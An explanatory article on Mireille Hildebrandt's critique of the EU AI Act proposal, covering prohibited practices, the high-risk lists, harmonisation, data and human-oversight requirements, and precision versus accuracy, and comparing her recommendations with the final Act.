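# Mireille Hildebrandt on the EU AI Act

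## Hildebrandt, the AI Act and legal protection by design

Mireille Hildebrandt (born 1958) is a Dutch lawyer and philosopher of technology who studies what computing does to law. The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for others and leaves most of the rest alone. Hildebrandt commented in detail on the draft that the European Commission published on 21 April 2021 (the proposal). The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the final Act), has been in force since 1 August 2024.

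For years Hildebrandt held two chairs at once, one as research professor of "Interfacing Law and Technology" in the law faculty of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the other in the science faculty of Radboud University in Nijmegen. At Radboud she taught law to master's students of computer science, and that course led to her textbook *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk*. She retired from Radboud on 1 July 2024, according to Radboud University's *Hildebrandt to be Professor Emerita from July 2024*, and is now professor emerita at both universities.

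From 2019 to 2024 she also led COHUBICOL ("Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law"), with a grant from the European Research Council. Computational law here means legal work that software performs or shapes, such as programs that predict how a court will rule, or tax rules written as executable code. In *Rechtstreeks* (2024), from the Dutch Council for the Judiciary (Raad voor de rechtspraak), Hildebrandt describes how her team of lawyers and computer scientists picked thirty legal technologies and asked two main questions of each: what its makers claim it does, and how they back up that claim. For commercial products the second question usually had no good answer, because the business model depends on secrecy. In Radboud University's *Computer output always lags behind; law is forward-looking* she complains that vendors hide behind trade secrets and nobody gets to look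 "under the bonnet". Much of what she wanted from the AI Act was for vendors to have to answer those two questions before they sell.

### Three texts about a draft

Hildebrandt's views on the Act appear mainly in three texts of quite different kinds. The most direct is *The proposal for an EU AI Act of 21 April 2021* (Hildebrandt, 2021), her feedback to the Commission, dated 19 July 2021. It goes through the draft by topic and often by article, and suggests specific rewordings. It is a working document, and some of the comments are a single line with no supporting argument.

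Four months later, Hildebrandt (2021) took a wider view in *How to Regulate AI*, a lecture at the Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam. The lecture was published as slides, which contain her claims but few of her reasons. According to IViR's announcement, *How to regulate AI?* (2021), the question behind the lecture was whether a law like the AI Act can help stop legal systems from turning into computational engines that decide how rules apply. The slides also include what she calls Question Zero, to be asked of any new technology: which problems does it solve, which does it leave unsolved, and which does it create? Baijens (2026), in *Mireille Hildebrandt over recht, de rechtstaat, kunstmatige intelligentie en ethiek*, reports that she was still asking it in September 2026, by then with "and for whom?" added.

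The third text, *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (Hildebrandt, 2022), is a review article in a scientific journal. It has the fullest reasoning but a narrower subject, recommender systems, the software that selects which products, posts or films a person sees. Its final part discusses EU law as a "choice architecture", the set of choices that an environment leaves open. Nudge theorists use the term for ways of steering consumers. Hildebrandt applies it to companies and argues that the AI Act would restrict their choices when they design a system.

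All three texts discuss the proposal, and her other writing adds little on the adopted law. Her chapter on AI legislation in the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Comparative Law* is, according to COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt publishes paper on 'Global competition and the convergence of AI Law'*, an overview of definitions and approaches that includes the Act's likely influence outside Europe. Her 2024 article in *Rechtstreeks* appeared in the year the Act was adopted but does not discuss it. Her recommendations therefore concern a draft, and changes made between that draft and the final Act, whether toward her recommendations or away from them, do not show what she thinks of the adopted law.

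### The proposal as she described it

Hildebrandt began her feedback with "My first impression is one of awe." The draft connected concerns about health and safety to concerns about fundamental rights "without reinventing the wheel", by building on existing EU law for potentially dangerous products, including machinery, toys, medical devices and aircraft.

In outline, that body of law requires a check, called a conformity assessment, that a product meets the legal requirements before the manufacturer may sell it. The manufacturer can do this alone for some products, but for others a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to carry out such assessments, must take part. The requirements are general, so European standards organisations write detailed technical standards at the Commission's request. A manufacturer who follows one of these harmonised standards gets a presumption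 of compliance, which means the authorities must assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

The proposal applied the same framework to AI, with the provider in place of the manufacturer. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The final Act calls the organisation or professional that uses the system the "deployer". The proposal used the word "user", which is easily misunderstood, so Hildebrandt took care to explain that it did not cover end-users. If a welfare agency buys software to assess applications, the software company is the provider, the agency is the deployer, and the applicant is neither.

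Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act extends product law in two ways. It adds fundamental rights to health and safety, and it regulates one technology across many sectors. Hildebrandt admired this construction, but Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, examine the concepts and regulatory architecture on which the Act relies and find good reasons for scepticism. A laboratory can test whether a teddy bear's eyes come off, but it is much less obvious what test would show that a welfare program respects the rights of the people it assesses.

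The proposal's scope depended first on its definition of an AI system, which Hildebrandt broke down into four conditions. The system had to be software, and its developers had to have used a technique from a list that ran from machine learning to logic-based and statistical methods. It also had to serve objectives defined by humans, and its output had to influence the environment it interacted with. On this reading, even a spreadsheet could qualify if an authority used it to decide on social security benefits from data about the applicant. Hildebrandt found that "perfectly reasonable", because the definition depended on the software's impact, not its sophistication. When the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, suggested limiting the definition to systems that achieve their objectives by "learning, reasoning, or modeling", she warned that this might seriously restrict the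 Act's scope. The final Act moved in that direction. Its recital 12 leaves out systems that only execute rules defined solely by people, which probably excludes her spreadsheet.

The Commission took a risk-based approach, in which legal duties depend on how much risk a type of use seems to pose. In brief, Article 5 of the proposal prohibited four practices: harmful manipulation, harmful exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by or for governments, and, with exceptions, the live use of remote biometric identification (such as face recognition) by law enforcement in public places.

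The proposal allowed high-risk systems only if they met detailed requirements. A system was high-risk if it was a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by the product laws in Annex II, where the danger is mostly to health and safety. It was also high-risk if its use appeared in Annex III, which lists uses that mainly threaten fundamental rights, such as deciding who gets a job, a place in education, credit or a social benefit. Hildebrandt sorted the requirements by purpose. Some require verification, validation and testing of the claimed functionality before the system reaches the market. Others require the provider to anticipate harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and to prevent or reduce it, under both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

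Finally, the proposal imposed transparency duties on certain systems, whatever their risk class. For instance, people had to know that they were dealing with a machine. The proposal did not cover military AI.

Popular summaries of the Act like to draw a pyramid, with every system on exactly one level. Hildebrandt read the proposal differently. The categories overlap: a system with transparency duties may also count as high-risk if an employer uses it for recruitment, and a system that is not high-risk may still form part of a prohibited practice. Part of the reason seems to be that the categories sort different things. Article 5 bans practices, a term the proposal left undefined and which she took to mean the marketing or use of a system in a way that affects people, whereas the high-risk rules attach to the systems themselves. She called the arrangement "potentially confusing". A company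 that has checked one category is not finished with the other two. (Her objections to where the Commission drew the lines are a separate matter from this point about structure.)

The draft placed most obligations on providers and some on importers, distributors and deployers. It gave no new individual rights to people affected by AI systems. Hildebrandt described it as mainly, perhaps solely, administrative law, under which supervisors oversee companies and can fine them, while anyone harmed by a system must seek a remedy elsewhere.

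The proposal then spent three years in the legislative process. According to Taylor Wessing's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Council published its position in December 2022, the European Parliament drew up its own, and the institutions then reached a provisional agreement in December 2023. The final Act is dated 13 June 2024.

### What she means by legal protection by design

These comments draw on an idea that Hildebrandt calls legal protection by design. She had been working on it since well before the proposal, and it starts from a claim about writing.

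Modern law consists of text. Someone who gives an order aloud can correct a listener who misunderstands it, but a legislature cannot do that with the thousands of people who read its statute years later. The legislature can therefore lay down binding norms, as Hildebrandt put it in Amsterdam, but it cannot control how others interpret them. Courts ultimately decide what the norms mean.

Suppose a statute grants a benefit to people who do not "share a household" with another adult, and a woman who lets her spare room to a student applies. The wording is open to argument, so an official may say that the two share a household, the woman may say that a tenant is not a housemate, and a judge can settle it. Contestability is the ability of affected people to dispute how someone has applied a rule or made a decision about them. In her article for the Raad voor de rechtspraak, Hildebrandt calls the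 gap between a legal norm and its application a feature of the law, not a bug, because it makes dispute possible. She does not think that every reading is equally good. Judges have to respect the law and earlier rulings, and higher courts can overturn their decisions.

Now the agency automates its decisions. A computer can't apply the phrase "share a household" directly, so a developer replaces it with something a machine can check, such as whether two adults have the same registered address. The address is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for sharing a household. By choosing it, the developer interprets the phrase for every future applicant without hearing any of them. The program refuses the woman's application, and the standard letter she receives doesn't show that anyone interpreted the phrase.

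A system that learned from old case files would close off the dispute in another way. It calculates that applicants like her usually turn out to be ineligible, and this prediction gives her no argument to answer. In *Legal Protection by Design*, Hildebrandt describes this as a difference in force. Code can compel an outcome and data-driven systems can predict one without reasons, whereas people can disobey a written norm and then argue about it. Hildebrandt also argues that a system trained on past decisions repeats them, while law has to be able to change.

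Hildebrandt accepts some use of computers by agencies. Supporters of "rules as code", a movement to publish legislation in executable form, promise speed, scale and predictability, and in the 2024 article she accepts that some parts of tax and social security law may lend themselves to it. She values predictability too. In her slides, she calls for legal certainty combined with contestability, and a program that treats identical files identically provides much of that certainty. She and the supporters of rules as code disagree about whether people must give up contestability to get it.

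Hildebrandt's answer is legal protection by design, which she defines as building into the information and communication infrastructure the protection that fundamental rights and the checks and balances of the rule of law provide. Developers have to make a system testable, since nobody can seriously contest the output of a program that nobody can examine. They may also have to choose default settings that add procedural checks or correct for bias. In the benefits case, this could mean that the agency tests the address rule on unusual households before relying on it, that the refusal letter names the rule and the data behind it, and that an official can set the refusal aside. Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already imposed one such duty by requiring data protection by design and by default.

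Hildebrandt distinguishes legal protection by design from several similar phrases. "Legal by design" is worded most like it but differs most in meaning. It refers to translating legal rules into code so that compliance becomes automatic, as in a self-executing contract. Hildebrandt thinks the expression contradicts itself. Following the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, she holds that a law nobody can disobey is no longer law, only discipline or administration. The automated refusal is legal by design, at least in the agency's view, because the rule and its application have become the same thing.

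Ethics by design, or values by design, starts from the observation that every design carries some values, whether or not the designer notices. Hildebrandt agrees, but she wants those values to be fundamental rights and the rule of law, and she wants them to come from democratic legislation. In her slides, she says bluntly that the alternative is to depend on the ethical inclinations of developers or of the big technology companies that fund them. An agency with a conscientious supplier may get a fair program, but a legal duty means the applicant does not have to rely on the supplier's conscience.

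The American lawyer Lawrence Lessig's "code as law" is a theory of how behaviour is regulated, while the other two are methods for designing systems. Lessig treats the architecture of computer systems as a separate force that regulates behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. Hildebrandt objects that these forces overlap, and that how far code determines behaviour depends on what a given system makes possible or difficult for its users. Her own concept is also meant to keep the power of code open to challenge, whereas Lessig's theory only describes that power.

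Legal protection by design gives a clearer account of what a system must allow than of how to engineer it. The COHUBICOL project planned to develop examples through thought experiments, without building any applications of computational law, and Hildebrandt writes of a "vertiginous challenge" to the methods of both lawyers and computer scientists.

Hildebrandt nevertheless found parts of legal protection by design in the duties the proposal placed on providers. Article 14(3)(a) of the proposal required them to build in human oversight where technically feasible, and Article 15 required them to design for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. She also counted the duty to keep logs, because logs help to hold someone to account. In the benefits case, an official could use such features to reverse the refusal and an inspector could use them to trace how it was made, but the proposal gave the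 applicant no right to demand either.

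## Which AI uses should be banned or treated as high-risk

Hildebrandt admired the structure of the Commission's proposal, but she wanted longer lists of prohibited practices (Article 5) and high-risk uses (Annex III). Apart from products covered by existing safety law, a system on neither list would face at most a transparency duty. She also objected to a condition in Article 5.

### The requirement of individual harm

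Three of the four bans in the proposal depended on the system's effects. Article 5 banned manipulative systems, and systems that exploited vulnerable people, only if they caused or were likely to cause someone physical or psychological harm. It banned social scoring only if the scoring led to unfavourable treatment. Hildebrandt called this requirement "highly problematic".

The damage from an AI system may not fall on anyone in particular. Suppose a campaign uses AI to find wavering voters and sends them messages that make voting seem pointless. Each person who stays at home loses very little and suffers no physical or psychological harm, but their combined absence may change the result of the election. Hildebrandt had this kind of damage in mind when she wrote about disruption to the public sphere, and about surveillance that discourages people from speaking freely even though nobody can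 point to a victim.

Citing the record of tort law, under which people claim compensation for wrongs, she also argued that individual harm is next to impossible to prove, even when it is probable. The proposal would have required such proof for fines as well as for compensation. She suggested that strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault, could "resolve" this second problem but not the first. Even that may overstate what strict liability can do, since a claimant normally still has to prove the harm. But the words "likely to cause" in the proposal would have let a regulator act against manipulation before anyone was hurt, so the burden of proof was lighter than she suggested.

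Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, add that harm can build up even when no single event is serious enough to count. They compare this to the law on intimate partner violence, which increasingly looks at patterns of control as well as separate assaults. They also report the Commission's examples for its two manipulation bans: an inaudible sound that keeps truck drivers driving too long, and a talking doll that lures a child into dangerous games. The bans would rarely matter if those cases were typical.

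The final Act keeps a looser version of the condition. In the final Article 5, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the ban on manipulation covers systems with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so an intention to distort is no longer essential. The harm may fall on a group and need not be physical or psychological, but it must be "significant". The ban on exploiting vulnerability now also protects people in a weak social or economic situation, though the harm must still fall on a person. The campaign against voting might now be banned if a court accepts that voters manipulated into staying at home have suffered significant harm as a group. Damage to the election itself is still not a ground for a ban, but the final Annex III treats systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk.

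### Social scoring by companies

The proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, and Hildebrandt saw no reason for this limit. Data brokers, advertising intermediaries and large platforms also sort people by their behaviour, and she described the result as an impenetrable web of "nudge-software" that has disrupted both democratic processes and markets. She said much of it is built on pseudo-science. The requirements for high-risk systems might expose this, but it was unclear whether they would apply, and she did not trust the companies to assess themselves. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius made a more concrete objection to the limit. They argued that private firms control delivery, telecommunications and transport, and that exclusion from these can hurt a person as badly as exclusion from a public service.

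The final Act no longer limits the ban to public authorities. It also drops "trustworthiness", the undefined quality that the forbidden scores were supposed to measure. The ban still applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. It probably covers a landlord who turns down a tenant because of a score built from her social media posts, but not an advertising system that picks which of two holiday offers she sees. Much of Hildebrandt's complaint was about systems of the second kind.

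Even in the landlord's case, the parties may argue over the words "leading to", which the final Act keeps. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the vendor of a score to blame the customer for what happened, and the customer to reply that the score was not decisive.

### Biometric identification in public places

The proposal banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions: searching for particular victims of crime, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects of certain offences. Hildebrandt accepted the first two as narrow enough. The third covered offences that allow a European arrest warrant and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, which she said was "not a proper threshold for 'serious crime'". Because the test uses the maximum sentence, even a minor instance of a broadly defined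 offence can meet it.

The final Act raises the threshold from three years to four. According to the recital in Springlex (2024), the threshold helps to ensure that an offence is serious enough to justify live identification. The extra year probably makes little difference, particularly as the threshold still depends on each country's sentencing law. The change in the list of offences may matter more. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex II* includes terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and environmental crime, but not fraud, which can justify a European arrest warrant. The European Parliament had wanted to go much further than the final Act, and further than Hildebrandt had asked. According to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*, it supported a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance in June 2023, before the December compromise restored the police exceptions.

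She asked why private companies could use the same technology in public places. She wanted a ban with strict exceptions, because misidentifying someone can have far-reaching consequences for them. She also cited a joint opinion in which the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned of "the end of anonymity" in such places.

Data protection law offers a partial answer. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the GDPR requires valid consent from every person scanned unless a proportionate national law authorises the scanning, and a shopping centre has almost no way to obtain that consent. If they are right, a ban in the AI Act would mostly have repeated an existing one, though in plainer words and with a separate regulator. The final Act's ban still applies only to law enforcement. The Act leaves other uses to the GDPR and classifies remote biometric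 identification as high-risk wherever the law permits it. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had pointed out, the ban also covers only the *use* of live identification, so it does not stop a European company from selling such a system to a foreign government.

### Emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and neuro-influencing

Emotion recognition systems infer feelings from faces, voices or other bodily signals. Biometric categorisation systems use such signals to assign people to groups, for instance by ethnicity. The proposal required little more for either than telling people that the system was in use. Hildebrandt wanted to ban both, along with "neuro-influencing", with narrow exceptions for purposes such as health. She did not define "neuro-influencing", but the medical exceptions she had in mind were devices such as a brain implant that decodes speech for a paralysed person, so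 she seems to have meant systems that work directly on or through the nervous system.

She argued that these systems rest on "highly problematic evidence" and can still do great damage, especially to people who do not fit the categories their designers took for granted. If legislators would not ban them, she said, they should at least put them in Annex III, so that developers would have to meet the highest scientific standards.

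The poor science behind today's emotion recognition is a good reason to distrust it, but a weaker reason to ban it permanently. An employer who could read every employee's mood accurately would have more power over them. Hildebrandt's other concern, that such systems make people afraid to behave freely, would still apply if the technology improved.

The final Act bans some of these uses and treats others as high-risk. It bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans biometric categorisation that infers someone's race, political views, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for law enforcement. Emotion recognition in other settings is high-risk, as is other biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics.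 The Act doesn't list neuro-influencing separately. The ban on subliminal techniques could cover such a system, but only if it distorts behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is likely to.

The 2024 text also added bans on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits and on building face databases by untargeted scraping. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) notes that the Commission must review the list of bans every year. An amending regulation of July 2026, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). None of the six bans added since the proposal requires proof of harm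 to an individual, so on that point they are closer to what Hildebrandt wanted than the older parts of Article 5.

It is hard to tell how well any of this works in practice. Early in 2026, a year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

### Gaps in Annex III

Hildebrandt wrote that the choice of systems in Annex III "seems arbitrary" because point 1 referred to a technology, biometrics, while points 2 to 8 referred to contexts such as education, employment and policing. Mixing the two does not by itself make the list arbitrary, but her proposed additions support her criticism better. The proposal listed credit scoring but not insurance, although an insurer's model can also shut people out of something they need, and the Commission never explained how it had chosen the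 eight areas. Besides biometrics, she asked for four additions, and she also wanted the list to cover all software intended to research, apply or decide the law. The final list, in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), only partly meets the four requests.

| Field | What Hildebrandt wanted to add | What the final Annex III covers |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Health-related AI outside product law, including apps, social networks and data brokers | Eligibility for public healthcare, emergency calls and emergency patient triage |
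| Insurance | Life, health, real estate and other insurance | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance |
| Energy use | Systems that use consumption data to infer, for example, religion or likely default | Only safety components in energy supply |
| Housing | Systems that may discriminate, for instance by ethnicity or gender | No entry of its own; public assistance and credit scoring cover some cases |

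The energy entry shows how easily a list can omit the use it was meant to cover. Hildebrandt had explained that she meant a supplier's use of meter data to learn about a household, not the safety of the grid, which was already in the proposal. The list still omits that use, unless the supplier turns the data into a credit score.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the annex's eight areas. Those areas may be broader than they seem. One is access to essential services, and recital 58 of the final Act names housing and electricity as examples. The Commission could therefore argue that software for selecting tenants belongs in that area.

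Being on the list also matters less than it did in 2021. Under the final Act, a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it does not materially influence a decision, for example because it only sorts incoming documents or improves the wording of a finished text. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The amending regulation of 2026 left Annex III unchanged but postponed the related duties until 2 December 2027.

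### When a system is on neither list

Hildebrandt worried even more about gaps in the lists because of an argument she took from Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius about harmonisation, which replaces differing national rules with a common European one. Some EU laws set only a minimum, so member states may add stricter rules. Others also set the maximum ("maximum harmonisation"), so national authorities must set aside any conflicting national rule and admit every product that complies.

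The proposal appeared to be of the second kind. Its stated scope was the marketing and use of AI systems in general, and one of its aims was to keep member states from imposing restrictions it did not authorise. Yet nearly all its duties applied only to high-risk systems, so the EU would limit national rules across the whole of AI while regulating only a small part of it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call the result a "cliff edge", from some rules to practically none.

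Software that ranks applicants for a flat is not on the high-risk list, so the Act does not require the provider to test it for discrimination. If a member state then passes its own law requiring such tests before sale, the provider can object that the EU has already settled what a seller of AI must do. Tenants would then have less protection than they might have had without the Act. Hildebrandt wrote that unless the lists were right, the Act might bring "less rather than more protection", because it would legitimise every system left off them.

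Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius are more cautious than her summary suggests. They are confident that the proposal fully harmonised the *marketing* of AI systems, with limited exceptions that need the Commission's approval. They find it unclear how far member states could still regulate the *use* of those systems. In a case brought by Philip Morris, the EU's Court of Justice had left member states room for stricter tobacco rules, but the directive in that case expressly harmonised only "certain" aspects of packaging. The proposal lacked such wording, so even existing French rules on the transparency of public algorithms might have had to be dropped. They also accept that common rules make sense for high-risk systems, where the requirements are complex.

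The GDPR, consumer law and the EU's rules against discrimination still apply to unlisted systems. A landlord who rejects tenants because of their ethnicity, for example, breaks the law with or without software. But a member state might lose the power to add its own rules about AI.

The final Act returns some of that power to member states. Article 5(5) lets them pass more restrictive laws on remote biometric identification, and Article 2(11) allows national rules that give workers more protection when employers use AI. But a company could cite these provisions against a national law on tenant selection, arguing that legislators stated explicitly where they wanted to allow stricter rules. Until a court rules on such a case, Hildebrandt's warning remains plausible but unproven.

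### Whether rights can be handled as risks

All sides in these disputes assume that legislators can sort uses of AI by how much risk they pose to people's rights. The final Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition works well enough for the physical safety of a lift, but it is less clear what it means for a right such as freedom of expression.

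Hildebrandt's preferred test for a new technology is Question Zero, which covers the problems it solves, leaves unsolved and creates. Her 2021 slides insist that this is "NOT a CBA", or cost-benefit analysis. A cost-benefit analysis has to express everything in numbers, using proxies for whatever cannot be counted directly. She writes that "to quantify you need to qualify", meaning that someone has to decide what counts as a violation before anyone can count violations. The same slides say that things that matter are not computable, but that people can make them computable in different ways, "and the difference matters".

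An energy supplier that wants to predict which customers will stop paying could weigh the losses it would avoid against the number of customers it would wrongly flag, multiplied by some cost for each. The result depends on that cost, and on whether the supplier counts a customer whose religion the model has inferred from her meter but whom it never flags. Under Question Zero, that inference would count as a problem the software creates. The supplier would also have to consider what the software leaves unsolved, since an accurate prediction does not make a customer who cannot pay any better off. Baijens reports that Hildebrandt later added "for whom?", which is easy to overlook when the effects on different people are combined into a total.

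Question Zero includes no rule for what to do when the answers conflict. Hildebrandt leaves that to a decision "as a people, as a polity". A defender of cost-benefit analysis could reply that the polity will still weigh advantages against disadvantages, but without showing its figures. Hildebrandt distrusts calculation, but she did not reject the proposal's risk-based approach. In her comments on the lists, she mostly asked for uses to be moved into a stricter category.

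The opposite complaint is that the Act is not risk-based enough. On this view, people take risks to gain benefits, so a law based only on harms will forbid or burden too much. In medicine, for example, an opaque system may diagnose more accurately than one whose reasoning doctors can follow. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by a greater benefit, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows this too. Fixed lists make the problem worse because they cover harmless tools in a listed field and miss dangerous ones outside it. The remedy would be to classify uses on evidence, weigh benefits separately against risks, and have the Commission revise the categories as it learns more. At present, benefits are one of several factors the Commission considers when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III.

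Supporters of this approach and Hildebrandt both find the choice of high-risk uses arbitrary, and both worry about health software that falls outside the law on medical devices. They disagree about what should replace the current list. More evidence would help with the health apps, but it cannot settle how serious a harm it is to wrongly infer someone's religion.

Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta object to the risk-based approach itself in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. Leufer and Hidvegi have both worked at the digital rights organisation Access Now. The three argue that the AI Act's move away from the GDPR's "rights-based" approach undermines the protection of human rights. An applicant for the flat has rights over her personal data under the GDPR whether or not anyone has classified the software as risky, but her protection under a risk-based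 law depends on a classification made before she applied. The harmonisation argument strengthens this objection, since a mistake in the list may also block a national remedy.

Rights law also weighs interests, so its contrast with a risk-based approach is not absolute. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on rights if they are necessary and proportionate. But it also protects the essence of each right, and a court applying it considers what happened to the individual in the case. A risk category covers a whole class of uses, and a large total benefit can hide a serious wrong to a few people. The lists therefore seem defensible for deciding which systems authorities should examine first, but much less so for deciding who deserves protection.

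Evidence could help resolve some of this disagreement, though not whether a benefit to many people can justify violating the rights of one. If regulators and courts found as much discrimination in unlisted uses, such as tenant selection, as in listed ones, such as credit scoring, the present lists would be harder to defend. If people affected by unlisted uses regularly won cases under the GDPR or discrimination law, the gaps would matter less than Leufer and colleagues fear. The case for weighing benefits would be stronger if useful systems stayed off the market because of their category and later turned out to be safe elsewhere. Little of this evidence can exist before the duties for Annex III systems begin to apply in December 2027.

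## How high-risk systems are tested, standardised and certified

The requirements for high-risk systems include rules on data, documentation, human oversight and performance. Hildebrandt approved of most of them and called the articles on oversight and performance "excellent". She asked for changes mostly where the Commission had demanded something impossible or chosen too narrow a measurement. She objected more strongly to the conformity assessment, because most providers would check their own work.

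### Data "free of errors and complete"

Article 10 governs the data that developers use to train, tune and test a system. The proposal required these data to be "free of errors and complete", which Hildebrandt thought "sounds over the top". She did not elaborate, but no provider could have met this requirement literally. For example, software that ranks job applicants might learn from an employer's old personnel files. Some of those files would contain wrong dates or unfair appraisals, and none would record how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

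The final version of *Article 10* requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. This meets Hildebrandt's objection, but someone now has to decide how representative the data must be. Much of this work has gone to the European standards bodies. Davenport (2025), who convenes one of their working groups, devoted the slides of *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* to Article 10.

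Hildebrandt also asked how synthetic data, which is generated by a program to resemble real records, would fit the requirements. The Act still only partly settles this. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending regulation of July 2026, added Article 4a on sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. A provider may use such data to find and correct bias only if it cannot do so with other data, including synthetic data. The new article also clears up a contradiction she noticed in the 2021 draft, which seemed to create an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data while one of its recitals seemed to rule this out. Recital 9 of the amending regulation now describes the permission as a "legal basis", and Article 4a extends it to deployers and to providers of systems that are not high-risk.

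She also thought the draft paid too little attention to other choices developers make, such as the type of machine learning and the "hypothesis space", the range of possible patterns that the system may consider. Because of these choices, two companies could start from the same flawless personnel files and still produce software that ranks the same applicants differently.

### The presumption in Article 42

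Article 10(4) requires providers to take account of the particular setting in which people will use the system, including its geography and how people there behave. Hildebrandt called this paragraph "crucial" and was dismayed by Article 42 of the proposal, which required authorities to presume that a system met Article 10(4) if the provider had trained and tested it on data from the intended setting. She called this presumption "outrageous" because the world is "in flux", and said it went against everything else in Article 10.

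*A Typology of Legal Technologies* (Hildebrandt, 2023) describes software as "always running behind". Suppose a city's welfare agency buys software trained on the city's own files from 2019. Rents have since doubled, and many more adults share flats, so the files no longer describe the people who apply. The provider can still claim the presumption, because the files come from the right place and the right kind of applicant. An inspector who doubts the data then has to prove the mismatch.

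The presumption is narrower than her language suggests. It covers only Article 10(4), so the provider must still deal with errors and bias in the data. The final Act keeps the presumption, but the European Commission's *Article 42* refers to data "reflecting" the intended setting, where the proposal had "concerning". An inspector could now argue that the 2019 files no longer reflect the city. If courts accept that argument, the presumption does little harm but also has little effect, since it would protect only data that already satisfied Article 10(4). If they ask only where the data came from, her objection still holds.

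Legislators added another presumption in 2026. Under it, a system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### What an overseer has to understand

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The proposal called for those people to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system. The *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) tried to turn that phrase into concrete tasks. In the first, engineers describe accurately what the system can and cannot do.

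Hildebrandt asked what would happen if even the developers could not say what a system's capacities and limitations were, as may be the case with deep learning. Such a system's behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings that training adjusts automatically. She also found a tension within the draft, because Article 15 accepted that errors may arise from a system's interaction with people or other systems, and nobody can foresee all such interactions. She suggested that the overseer should instead have "relevant understanding of the capacities and limitations of the high-risk AI system".

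Under the final wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". This is close to Hildebrandt's suggestion, though the similarity does not show that her feedback caused the change. The final wording may also be slightly stricter, because her version accepts a partial understanding if it is relevant to the task, while the Act limits what overseers must understand but requires them to understand it properly.

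People can know what a system does badly without knowing how it works. A security guard can learn that a face-matching system makes more mistakes in poor light, and allow for that, without knowing why it matched two particular faces. The European Commission's *AI Act* page acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. The final wording therefore seems achievable for weaknesses that testing has revealed. It cannot help with weaknesses that nobody has tested for, which is a good reason to drop the word "fully".

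The article also requires that overseers be able to override the output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Before a deployer acts on a remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm the match. National or EU lawmakers can waive this second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, although a wrong match in these fields can lead to someone losing their liberty.

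### Accuracy, precision and recall

Hildebrandt's main comment on Article 15 was that performance should be measured by precision and recall as well as accuracy. She called precision and recall "far more relevant for affected natural persons". Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct. Precision is the share of the people a system flags who should be flagged, and recall is the share of the people who should be flagged whom the system does flag.

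An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A camera system scans 100,000 passers-by, of whom 10 are on a watch list. It finds 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 100 other people.

| | On the watch list | Not on the watch list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 99,890 | 99,891 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The system is right about 99,899 people, so its accuracy is about 99.9%. Its recall is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Its precision is 9 out of 109, or about 8%, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags are the wrong people. Accuracy is high despite this because almost everyone in the crowd is easy to classify correctly. A system that never flagged anybody would be useless but would have an accuracy of 99.99%.

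Precision depends on the share of wanted people in the crowd as well as on the software, which Hildebrandt's short comment does not mention. If 1,000 of the 100,000 passers-by were on the list, and the system found and wrongly flagged people at the same rates as before, its precision would be about 90%. A precision figure from a test with many wanted people is therefore a poor guide to precision on an ordinary shopping street, unless the provider also reports how common they were in the test.

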